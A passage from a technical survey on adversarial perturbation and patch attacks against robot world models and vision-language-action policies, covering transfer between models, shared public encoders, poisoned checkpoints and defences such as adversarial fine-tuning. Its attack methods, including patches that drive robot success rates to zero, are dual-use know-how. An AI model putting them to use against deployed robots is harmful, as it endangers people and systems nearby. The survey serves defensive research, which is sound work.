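It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the search procedure. WMAttack also chooses the perturbation budget, and in 14 of the 26 Atari games the winning setting allowed changes of at least 20 colour levels out of 255. Larger perturbations may explain part of the gain. The headline figure of 1.034 also comes from the best of six language models. The other five reached 0.715 to 0.916.

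An ablation, averaged over four attack methods, gives another reason to doubt the search's contribution. Removing both the retrieval of old settings and the feedback loop reduced the drop only from 0.665 to 0.615. Removing the retrieval alone reduced it to 0.349, a weaker attack than with both removed. The study is good evidence that attack settings matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that this particular search caused the improvement.

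### Attacking with queries alone

The WMAttack search on DMC also included Square Attack, which needs the agent's outputs but no gradients. It changes square regions of the image at random and keeps the changes that increase the loss. Its average drop over the 20 tasks was about 0.09, compared with 0.43 to 0.65 for the other four methods. The one exception was a task in which a finger spins an object, where the drop reached 0.730.

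Guo and colleagues limited Square Attack to 160 steps per perturbation, which is few for a method that works by trial and error. More steps might make the attack stronger, but there is little time for them when the robot is moving, because the next camera frame soon makes the last perturbation out of date. An attacker has much more time to perturb the goal image, because this can be done before the episode, but would still need some output that shows whether each trial change helped.

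An attacker who can't compute gradients can also estimate them by querying the model. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) attacked the predicted futures of robot models. Where a model's internal design blocked the gradient, they changed the whole image slightly in random directions and estimated the gradient from the resulting outputs. *BadWAM*, the attack on world-action models mentioned earlier, also queries its target at least once per replanning step.

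### What transfer means

Researchers use "transfer" to describe different kinds of results. Bhosikar and colleagues write that their attack transfers across LeWorldModel's four tasks, but they recomputed the perturbation on each task's encoder, so they showed that the method carries over without testing whether the same altered pixels do. The WMAttack results on TD-MPC2 and IRIS are of the same kind. An attacker without the target's weights needs a stronger form of transfer, in which pixels computed on one model harm another model that wasn't used to compute them.

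The linear estimate from earlier suggests why this can work even between models that agree only slightly. Suppose that the attacker takes an FGSM step using the gradient of a substitute model, and that this gradient has the same sign as the target's for a share $p$ of the colour values. If all the target's gradients are equally steep, the increase in the target's loss is

$$(2p - 1)\,\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

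where $g_i$ is the target's own gradient. With $p = 0.5$, the two models are unrelated and the expected gain is zero. With $p = 0.55$, the attacker gets 10% of the white-box effect. On a 224 × 224 colour image that is still about 67 times the typical effect of random noise with the same budget.

Research on transfer between control policies predates latent planners. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extended the study of transfer from image classifiers to game-playing agents. Perturbations computed on one Atari policy also harmed separately trained policies, including some trained with a different algorithm, though usually less than a white-box attack did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) found that the directions to which policies are most sensitive are related even across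 different games. Neither study tested policies with a latent world model. Both computed perturbations on the policies themselves, so they don't show whether a perturbation made on an image classifier would work on a control agent's encoder.

### Transfer between Dreamer agents

In ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on one of four Dreamer-type agents also work on the other three. They used a multi-step attack with momentum. Momentum averages the gradient over successive steps, which makes the perturbations less specific to the agent they were computed on. The paper reports the transfer drop, which is 1 minus the nAUC score described earlier.

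Perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE caused average drops of 0.76 to 0.77 on the other agents, and those from Dreamer caused drops of 0.55 to 0.56. In this small group, the size of the drop therefore depended more on which agent produced the perturbation than on which agent received it.

These figures overstate the effect of the calculated pattern because they also include the small drop from a clean return below 1,000 and the effect of random noise. Averaged over all ten DMC tasks, noise alone gave the four agents drops of 0.18 to 0.40 on this scale. Without the noise result for the same task, it is impossible to say exactly how much of the 0.55 comes from the calculated pattern.

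The test also covers only one task, the easier version of Reacher. On that task, WMAttack's white-box search caused a drop of only 0.139 with changes of 10 colour levels. The largest ARB4WM budget allows at least 20 levels, which may be why even transferred perturbations did so much damage. The two studies use different measures and training runs, so this comparison is only rough.

The four agents are also unusually alike. They are the same size, perform the same calculations at run time, and share R2-Dreamer's training recipe. An attacker who has to guess a private agent's design should expect less agreement between the models. The experiment shows that transfer between latent world models is possible under favourable conditions.

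### Agents that share a public encoder

Some planners use encoders that anyone can download, so an attacker doesn't have to guess at them. *DINO-WM* uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for comparing world models, keeps that encoder in its version of DINO-WM. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner, is similarly built on the V-JEPA 2 video encoder.

Such a planner can be adapted to a new task without changing its encoder. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), which examines why these planners fail without any attack, fine-tuned everything except the encoder. That was 19.8 million parameters for DINO-WM and about 305 million for V-JEPA 2-AC. A company could do this with private data and keep the fine-tuned weights secret, but an attacker could still use the public encoder to compute the latent state of any image. The result would be exact if the attacker cropped and scaled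 the image the same way the agent does.

The attacker would still not know how the private dynamics model responds to the shift. A targeted attack on the goal image would avoid much of this uncertainty. LeWorldModel trains its own encoder, so an outsider has no copy of it to work with unless the developer publishes the weights.

The most direct test of an attack through a shared encoder comes from world-action models, which generate a robot's actions without using a planner to search over rollouts. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) optimised a visible patch using only a public image encoder and six frames from one task. The optimiser maximised the difference between the encoder's output and its clean value, averaged over all positions and channels. It took 500 steps and needed no actions, rewards or queries to the robot model.

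Lu and colleagues made one patch for each of two simulated benchmarks and tried it on several models. Each patch covered about 6.5% of the input and stayed unchanged, in the same position, throughout each episode.

| Model | Benchmark | Clean success | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0.00% |
| DreamWAM-uncond | LIBERO | 97.50% | 84.55% | 1.45% |
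| DreamWAM-joint | LIBERO | 97.70% | 86.10% | 1.00% |
| FastWAM | RoboTwin | 90.86% | 79.20% | 0.00% |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 86.62% | 82.40% | 10.60% |

The random patches did far less harm, so the attack doesn't work merely by hiding part of the scene. It also worked across models that turn the encoded image into actions in different ways.

A small patch can have this effect because the encoder's attention layer spreads the change across the image. Before this layer, less than 1% of the squared change lay outside the patch area. After it, the share was 71%, and in the final latent it was 79%. With a random patch, the share stayed near 1%. When Lu and colleagues restored the clean attention weights inside the encoder, about two thirds of the change in the latent and the action disappeared.

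The shift was also nearly the same in every scene. The average shift over 12 observations had a median cosine similarity of 0.98 with the shifts in 36 other observations. This explains how one fixed pattern can work throughout an episode. The single patterns of Lei and colleagues carried over less well, but they had to move the features to a chosen class.

The attacker has to know where the patch will appear. When Lu and colleagues moved the finished patch to another corner of the image, FastWAM's success rate rose to between 93.5% and 95.0%, about the same as with a random patch. New patches optimised for those corners worked perfectly. The patch also has to be large enough. Increasing its coverage from 3.35% to 3.96% of the input cut FastWAM's success rate from 65.60% to 3.85%.

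### Transfer between robot models with different designs

Patches transfer much less reliably between models that do not share an encoder. Lu and colleagues tested FastWAM against patches that other researchers' methods had produced on vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot actions. FastWAM still succeeded in about 76% of episodes, compared with 81.45% under a random patch.

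*VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports a similar gap within the vision-language-action family. Its own attack made the substitute model fail every time, but the strongest earlier method caused failure in only 37.53% of episodes on average when transferred to other models. The new attack makes the model mistake the patch for part of the robot's arm, which looks much the same in real and simulated images. Patches made from real robot recordings were about three times as effective as earlier ones on 12 models in simulation.

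*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) offers another explanation for transfer. It found a strong linear relationship between the features of the substitute and target models, so an attack that causes a large shift in the substitute's features should usually shift the target's too. A relationship found on ordinary images may not hold for attacked ones, though, since an attack may push the features far outside their usual range.

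The strongest results across different designs come from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They used FastWAM as a substitute model, with access to all its weights, and optimised a patch to change its last internal features before the action as much as possible. In the simulator, they placed the finished patch, a 25 cm square, under the object the robot had to handle. They also remade the TAPDreamer patch for this setting. The table gives average success rates over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

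| Robot model | Clean | Random patch | Encoder-only patch (TAPDreamer) | Action-feature patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (substitute) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 41.50% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 88.50% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 82.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 84.75% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 74.50% | 26.00% |

On the four unseen models, the encoder-only patch performed within four points of a random patch. Even on FastWAM, it was much weaker than in the original experiment, where it occupied the same pixels in every image. In this test it lay on the table, so its shape in the wrist camera's view changed as the arm moved, and objects could hide part of it.

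The action-feature patch was far more effective, so perturbations can transfer between quite different robot models. Its effect depended heavily on placement. When Liu and colleagues put the same patch elsewhere on the table, FastWAM's success rate was still 73% or more.

The patch's placement also gave the attacker some control over how the task failed. In six tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second object. Overall success fell to 2.33%, and in 90% of the failures the robot had handled the first object correctly. This is still much less control than choosing the robot's exact movements.

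### Whether latent planners are exposed

No published study appears to have attacked DINO-WM or V-JEPA 2-AC, either directly or through a public copy of the encoder. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who attacked a planner based on LaDi-WM. LaDi-WM predicts the future features of two public encoders, DINO and SigLIP. The planner samples several actions, predicts the result of each and picks the best.

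The planner's success rate fell from 55% to 5% with a perturbation budget of 0.01. The test covered one task with 20 episodes per budget, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The result makes it more plausible that planners built on public features are vulnerable. But Chen and colleagues computed the perturbation through the world model as well as the encoders, so the result doesn't show that access to the encoders alone would be enough.

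Their test of another robot model, RynnVLA-002, is inconclusive about transfer. Perturbations computed on one version of the model left another version's success rate at 100%, while a direct attack on the second version's actions reduced it to zero. But the first attack targeted the predicted images, which RynnVLA-002 does not use to choose its actions, so it might have failed even on the version used to compute the perturbations.

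A direct test on DINO-WM would be simple to set up. An experimenter could alter the goal image using only the public DINOv2 weights, then run the planner with a dynamics model that was not used to make the attack. Comparing the result with random noise and with a clean picture of the false goal would show whether access to the encoder alone is enough to control the planner. Repeating the test with an attack made on a different encoder would show whether the attack transfers between encoders or depends on shared weights.

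### Poisoned checkpoints

An attacker who controls the published weights can plant a backdoor in them and avoid computing perturbations later. In the backdoor study by Riaño and colleagues, the attacker needs to know whether the user will train a policy or plan by search, because the two require different poisoning, but does not need to know the user's goals, rewards or planner settings. The backdoor mostly stopped working once the trigger disappeared.

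A precaution against one of these two threats can increase a user's exposure to the other. Downloading well-known weights from a trusted developer lowers the risk of a backdoor, but anyone else can download the same encoder and compute perturbations for it. Training a private encoder has the opposite effect, but few users will be able to afford that as the models grow.

### What has worked with real cameras

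An attacker needs access to the image data to apply the perturbations that defeat LeWorldModel. Accessing the camera stream means breaking into the robot or its connection, but the goal image may be an ordinary stored file.

The evidence for attacks that place visible objects in front of the camera comes from robots that do not plan with latent world models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested vision-language-action models on a real PiPER robot arm. With printed patches in view, the arm succeeded in 20.3% of trials on average, or 45.8% with their proposed defence. Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and report that both versions disrupted a real robot's tasks.

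Lu and colleagues ran 50 trials per condition on a real SO-101 arm that had to put a banana in a bowl. The same patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. They define their attack as replacing pixels after the camera has captured the image, so the trials show that the patch works on images of a real scene, but not that a printed version would work.

A physical attacker may also have to keep the patch in view. In simulation, FastWAM's gripper commands began to recover at the first clean image after Lu and colleagues removed the patch. Some tasks still succeeded after 20 rounds of planning with the patch in place, but others failed because the robot had already dropped or misplaced the object.

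## Training encoders and dynamics models to resist perturbations

Nearly all the agents attacked so far were trained only on ordinary images. In adversarial training, the most prominent defence for image classifiers, the developer computes harmful perturbations during training and teaches the network to give the right output despite them. Researchers have applied this method to general-purpose image encoders, control policies and the dynamics model of a planner. No one appears to have tested it on the encoder of a world model, where the attacks on latent planners begin.

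### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

For a classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, adversarial training solves two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(o+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by perturbing an image $o$ with the correct label $y$. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over the training images.

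An encoder has no labels, so it needs another definition of the right output. The usual choice is the latent state that a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_{\text{ref}}$, gives for the clean image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{o} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert E_\theta(o+\delta) - E_{\text{ref}}(o) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and encode them, unaltered, with the frozen copy. These latent states are the targets.
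2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image, so that the attack doesn't start from a zero gradient while the two encoders are still identical.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD, typically for ten steps, to move each encoded image as far as possible from its target.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights to reduce the distances that remain.
5. Discard the perturbations, because they fit only the old weights.

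Adversarial training with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes eleven forward and backward passes through the encoder per weight update, where ordinary training takes one. PGD may not find the strongest perturbation, so a low training loss doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

### Why the encoder needs an anchor

If the developer left out the frozen copy and only minimised the distance between $E_\theta(o+\delta)$ and $E_\theta(o)$, the encoder could reduce that distance to zero by returning the same vector for every image. It could also shrink its outputs. Multiplying every latent state by 0.1 cuts the squared distance by 99%, but it shrinks the distances between scenes in the same proportion, so a planner that compares those distances is no safer.

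The frozen copy rules out both solutions, because the encoder has to reproduce targets that differ from image to image. It also limits how far the encoder can drift on clean images. Let $r$ be the largest distance from the target that any permitted perturbation of an image can cause. Zero is a permitted perturbation, so the clean latent state lies within $r$ of the target too, and the triangle inequality gives

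$$\lVert E_\theta(o+\delta) - E_\theta(o) \rVert \le 2r$$

In the LeWorldModel experiments, placing the block somewhere else took a shift of 7 to 18 units. If an encoder had $r$ below 3.5 on every image, no attack within the budget could produce a shift of 7 units or more.

The anchor can also be impossible to satisfy. If one altered image lies within the budget of two different scenes, the encoder returns a single vector for it, which must miss at least one of the two targets by at least half the distance between them. Such an image exists only if no colour value differs by more than $2\epsilon$ between the scenes, which is 8 levels when $\epsilon$ is 4/255. When the grey block in Push-T moves several pixels, the values along its edges change by far more than that, so an encoder could in principle be both precise and robust there, though training may not find one.

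Other methods avoid collapse without a frozen copy. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) compares clean and attacked views of an image and blocks the gradient through one view at a time. LeWorldModel's bell-curve term would also penalise a constant encoder. But Maes and colleagues describe earlier encoders of this type as highly prone to collapse when trained together with their dynamics model. A loss that rewards insensitivity would make collapse more likely. DINO-WM already has a suitable reference copy in its frozen DINOv2 encoder.

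### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

The anchored objective comes from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduces FARE, a method for protecting CLIP, the image encoder inside many systems that answer questions about pictures, without retraining those systems. FARE fine-tunes CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, without using the labels. Even with ten PGD steps per image, this takes only about 0.2% of the computing used for CLIP's original training.

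"Robust CLIP" compares FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of attacked ImageNet images close to the text embeddings of their correct labels. TeCoA adapts the encoder to a fixed list of classes. It also uses cosine similarity, so the length of each embedding can drift during training, whereas FARE's Euclidean loss keeps the length close to its original value.

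The table gives average accuracy on 13 classification datasets not used for fine-tuning, and the average score of LLaVA, a system that captions images and answers questions about them. The attacker had the weights of the encoder under test. The number after each method is its training budget.

| Encoder | Classification, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
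| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The larger training budget raised accuracy under the stronger attack by 12 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. Under the 4/255 attack it leads by only half a point, and that lead comes from a two-class medical dataset on which every encoder, including the original, scores about 50% or less. Without that dataset, both score about 31%.

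The protection also varies more between datasets than the averages show. At 4/255, the stronger FARE encoder kept 74.4% accuracy on a dataset of ten broad categories such as ships and dogs, but only 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft variants. Fine-tuning also reduced its accuracy on clean satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%. A planner needs an encoder that registers small differences, such as a block that has moved nine pixels, so the car and aircraft results may better indicate what it would lose.

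Adversarial images that worked against a system with the original CLIP encoder had almost no effect once FARE replaced it. With FARE, LLaVA scored 108.8 on captions for images perturbed using another CLIP-based system, about the same as on clean images. When the attacker used the FARE weights, the score fell to 40.9. A planner with a privately fine-tuned encoder might therefore resist perturbations computed on the public original, but publishing the new weights would remove much of that benefit.

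Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps per image for attacks that tried to make LLaVA print an exact sentence. These attacks succeeded on all 150 attempts against the original encoder and on none against FARE trained at 4/255. They were much less successful with only 500 steps, so a short attack can make an encoder look safer than it is. An exact sentence is also a harder target than a wrong answer, as the scores in the table confirm.

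### Later versions and retests

Later work has changed the training data, the loss or the part of CLIP being protected. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text descriptions back into training. Its experiments also confirm that TeCoA improves with the ten-step attack and two-epoch schedule that Schlarmann and colleagues adopted, so some of the apparent progress between methods can come from better settings. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends robust training to CLIP's text encoder, which a planner that takes its goal as an image doesn't have.

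*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) includes a much less favourable test of the fine-tuned encoders. The training images came from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the original CLIP was weaker to begin with. The attack budget was 4/255, the same as in training for each fine-tuned encoder in the table. PMG-AFT is a version of TeCoA that adds guidance from the original model.

| Encoder | Flowers, clean | Flowers, attacked | Aircraft, clean | Aircraft, attacked |
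|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.4 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 27.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.9 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 41.0 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

In the original study, FARE had kept 12.5% accuracy on attacked flower images. The drop to 0.6% suggests that the method depends heavily on the images and encoder it starts with. A few thousand robot recordings would provide far less variety for fine-tuning than ImageNet, although the agent would also encounter far less variety in use.

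Researchers disagree about whether anchoring the features helps. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on pictures and captions from the web, as CLIP's original training did, and finds that penalizing shifts in the image features markedly improves clean accuracy. PMG-AFT's developers had found no benefit from such a penalty and anchored the class scores instead. The newer paper argues that the penalty helps with web images because attacks distort their features more, which leaves more for the anchor to correct. It also tested earlier methods on 14 datasets, where TeCoA kept an average of 17.7% accuracy at 2/255 and 4.1% at 4/255.

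*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines FARE and TeCoA in one encoder. In its retest, FARE trained at 2/255 scored 70.6% on clean images, 44.6% at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255, close to the original results. Protection faded quickly beyond the training budget, as the score fell 26 points when the attack strength doubled. TeCoA did better than FARE on ImageNet but worse elsewhere.

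### Training a policy against false observations

Research on reinforcement learning sought to protect the agent's action instead of the encoded image. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial decision process, which adds an adversary to the standard mathematical description of an agent that collects rewards. In each true state $s$, the adversary shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the action takes effect in $s$.

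For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst such adversary is well defined. The expected future reward under it satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state. Finding the best policy is harder, and there may not be one, because protecting one state can mean giving up reward in another. Random behaviour can even beat a deterministic plan. In a three-state example, the policy that is best without an adversary earns nothing once the adversary switches the observations, while a policy that acts at random still earns something.

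Zhang and colleagues then bounded the loss from an attack by the change it causes in the policy's action probabilities:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ ranges from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$, but no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if attacks change the action probabilities by a $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ of less than about 0.01. It is a reason to keep the policy steady under attack, but it rarely provides a useful guarantee.

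The practical method adds a penalty to ordinary training. For a policy that returns an average action $\mu(s)$ with a fixed spread $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

An agent that chooses from a few actions, as in Atari games, only needs its best action to keep the highest score, so the penalty applies when a perturbation lets another action score as high.

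Simply attacking the agent during training worked badly. In Atari games played from pixels, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, agents trained with half their frames attacked did no better under attack than agents trained normally. Each table cell gives the clean score followed by the score under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Game | Ordinary training | Half the frames attacked | Smoothness penalty |
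|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 10.1 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 → 0.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 |

A likely reason is that an agent under attack seldom reaches situations where it could learn to play well. With the penalty, the agent gathers experience from clean images, and the training program adds perturbations only when it compares actions.

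The tests on simulated walking figures used numerical states instead of images, but they show that evaluating an agent with only a weak attack can overstate its robustness. On Hopper, a one-legged figure, an agent trained with the smoothness penalty scored 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under an attack that used the value predictor from training. Zhang and colleagues trained a new value predictor for a stronger attack, which cut the score to about 1,236.

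*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the agent against an adversary that also learns, instead of a fixed attack method. Training alternates between improving the adversary and improving the agent, each against the current version of the other. *Dynamics Model Based Adversarial Training For Competitive Reinforcement Learning* uses a model of the environment to account for later steps, because methods that consider only the current step work poorly in two-player games. This model helps train the policy but is not itself protected.

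The theory only partly fits latent world models. It assumes that the policy acts on one observation at a time, but Dreamer's policy also receives a memory that earlier perturbed images may have altered. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM have no policy to smooth. For them, the nearest equivalent would be to penalize how much a perturbation changes the differences between rollout costs, since those differences determine the plan.

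### What changes when the encoder feeds a dynamics model

A dynamics model learns to predict the latent states of one particular encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder changes both the model's input and the states it should predict. Suppose the new encoder's clean latent states lie within $c$ of the old ones, the dynamics model's Lipschitz constant is $L$ and its one-step error with the old encoder was at most $e$. Its error with the new encoder is then at most

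$$Lc + e + c$$

The first term comes from the shifted input and the last from the shifted target. With $L = 1.2$, $e = 0.02$ and $c = 0.05$, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.13. Even without an attack, a drift that would hardly matter to a classifier could therefore spoil a planner's predictions. The developer can keep $c$ small with a strong anchor, or fine-tune the dynamics model on the new latent states afterwards.

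Training both networks together would also let the loss cover the rollout. One possible objective starts from an attacked image and compares each prediction with the clean encoding of the real future:

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_{k=0}^{K} \lVert \hat z'_k - E_{\text{ref}}(o_{t+k}) \rVert^2\Big], \qquad \hat z'_0 = E_\theta(o_t+\delta), \quad \hat z'_{k+1} = P_\psi(\hat z'_k, a_{t+k})$$

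Here $\psi$ stands for the dynamics model's weights. Setting $K = 0$ recovers the encoder objective. The loss resembles the consistency losses of Park and colleagues, but with a worst-case perturbation instead of a randomly chosen photograph. The $k = 0$ term is necessary because a goal image passes through the encoder but not the dynamics model. If the model takes in several recent frames, the training attack should alter all of them. For Dreamer, the attack should also run over consecutive steps, so that training exposes the memory to the kind of accumulated error a real attack would produce.

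All these losses treat every direction in latent space alike, although only some directions change the plan. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, chose training images by their effect on the controller instead. In their system, a vision network turns an image into a series of waypoints, and a conventional controller with known equations of motion follows them. Every part is differentiable, so they could calculate how a change in the scene would raise the controller's cost $J$. Their adversary changes a compact description $v$ of the scene to $\bar v$ by minimising

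$$-J(\bar v) + \kappa \lVert v - \bar v \rVert^2$$

and an image generator draws the result. The second term keeps the new scene plausible. In the robot-arm task, the adversary moved obstacles towards the target. In a runway task, it blurred the centre line as fog would.

Compared with retraining on random changes of contrast, brightness and blur, retraining on the adversary's scenes reduced the controller's cost by 29% to 36% in unfamiliar conditions and by 36% to 50% on new scenes from the same adversary. Performance on ordinary scenes was slightly worse than with the random changes. The runway result is weaker evidence of generalization because the image generator had been trained on the night scenes used in the test, although the vision network had not.

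The study supports aiming the training at the controller's cost, but it didn't compare this with adversarial training of the vision network alone. It also used redrawn scenes rather than small pixel perturbations, and its controller doesn't use a learned latent dynamics model.

### No direct test inside a latent world model

No published study appears to have used an adversarially trained encoder in Dreamer, TD-MPC2, DINO-WM or LeWorldModel and then attacked the encoder's input images. Bhosikar and colleagues list adversarial training of the encoder as a possible defence for LeWorldModel but did not test it. The defences that Zhang, Tan and colleagues include in ARB4WM all process the image before it reaches the encoder.

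Several studies have made these encoders more robust to ordinary visual changes. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds an encoder on top of pretrained features to keep only the information that matters for control. When the background changed, planning success fell by 29.4% on average with an encoder trained entirely from scratch, but rose by 3.1% with DINOv2 features. *CF-JEPA* (2026) extends LeWorldModel with a loss for recovering the action from consecutive latent states and gives the latent space more structure. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned encoders. Partial fine-tuning gave the best combination of performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

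The last result matters for robust fine-tuning because changing only some layers may preserve more of what the encoder already does well. Tolerance of new backgrounds is still poor evidence that an encoder will tolerate attacks. DINOv2 features kept *JEPA-Bisim* stable, but Pulfer and colleagues disrupted features of the same kind with a small calculated perturbation.

### Adversarial World Modeling

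The closest approach to adversarial training of a latent planner leaves the encoder alone. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, fine-tuned the dynamics model of DINO-WM on perturbed latent states and actions. They call the method Adversarial World Modeling. Its objective is

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \lVert P_\psi(z_t + \delta_z,\; a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\Big]$$

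where $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ are the encodings of two consecutive recorded frames. Separate limits apply to each coordinate of $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$. The DINOv2 encoder stays frozen, and no pixel changes.

Each fine-tuning step starts with random perturbations, moves them once in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and clips them to their limits. It then updates the dynamics model to predict the original next state despite the perturbations. Fine-tuning takes one or two passes through the data.

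Training on perturbed inputs was meant to improve planning by gradient descent, which had worked poorly with DINO-WM. A planner that follows gradients can get stuck where the predicted cost changes erratically with the actions, and it often reaches latent states far from the training data. This training makes the cost vary more smoothly and covers more of those states. The table gives success rates before and after fine-tuning. Adam is a standard form of gradient descent with adaptive step sizes.

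| Task | Adam, one plan | Adam, replanning | CEM, one plan | CEM, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 54% → 82% | 76% → 92% | 78% → 94% | 92% → 92% |
| Point maze | 24% → 70% | 68% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 90% → 98% |
| Wall | 10% → 34% | 80% → 94% | 32% → 30% | 82% → 94% |

Gradient planning improved in every case and, with replanning, reached or passed the success rate of CEM on the original model in about a tenth of the time. The gains for CEM were less consistent. For Wall with a single CEM plan, the first figure is Parthasarathy and colleagues' own measurement, as they could not reproduce the 74% in the DINO-WM paper. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 trials per condition, so differences of a few points mean little. The Wall task uses the dataset in which Tian and colleagues later found faulty position labels.

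On two harder tasks, in which a robot arm arranges a rope or a pile of small particles, the method reduced the final error of gradient planning from 1.73 to 0.93 for the rope and from 0.30 to 0.24 for the particles. With CEM, the error fell from 0.93 to 0.82 for the rope but rose from 0.22 to 0.28 for the particles.

All these tests used clean images. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that adversarial training may also help against adversaries in the environment, but they did not test attacks on the camera or goal image.

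The benefit may not carry over to pixel attacks, which can shift the features much further than the training perturbations probably did. The perturbation limit for each latent coordinate was 0.05 for Push-T and 0.20 for the other tasks. If these figures are multiples of the latent states' standard deviation, as the description of the algorithm implies, the perturbations were at most about a fifth as long as the features. Pixel attacks with a budget of 8/255 turn DINOv2's features almost at right angles to their clean direction, which requires a shift at least about as long as the features.

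Simply raising the limits wouldn't solve this. The objective trains the dynamics model to give the same prediction for every latent state near $z_t$. If the limits are wide enough to include the encoding of a scene with the block somewhere else, the model learns to ignore the difference in the block's position. Planning got worse when Parthasarathy and colleagues made the latent perturbations too large, and they suspect that such perturbations change the meaning of the latent state.

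### Where to put the protection

Each part of the agent can correct only the errors that reach it in a recognisable form.

| Part trained to resist | What should stay the same | What it can't correct | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The latent state | Perturbations beyond those it learned to resist | CLIP, attacked with full access |
| Dynamics model | The predicted next state | A false goal, or a plausible false scene | DINO-WM, clean images only |
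| Policy | The action | Errors already stored in the memory | Atari agents without a world model |

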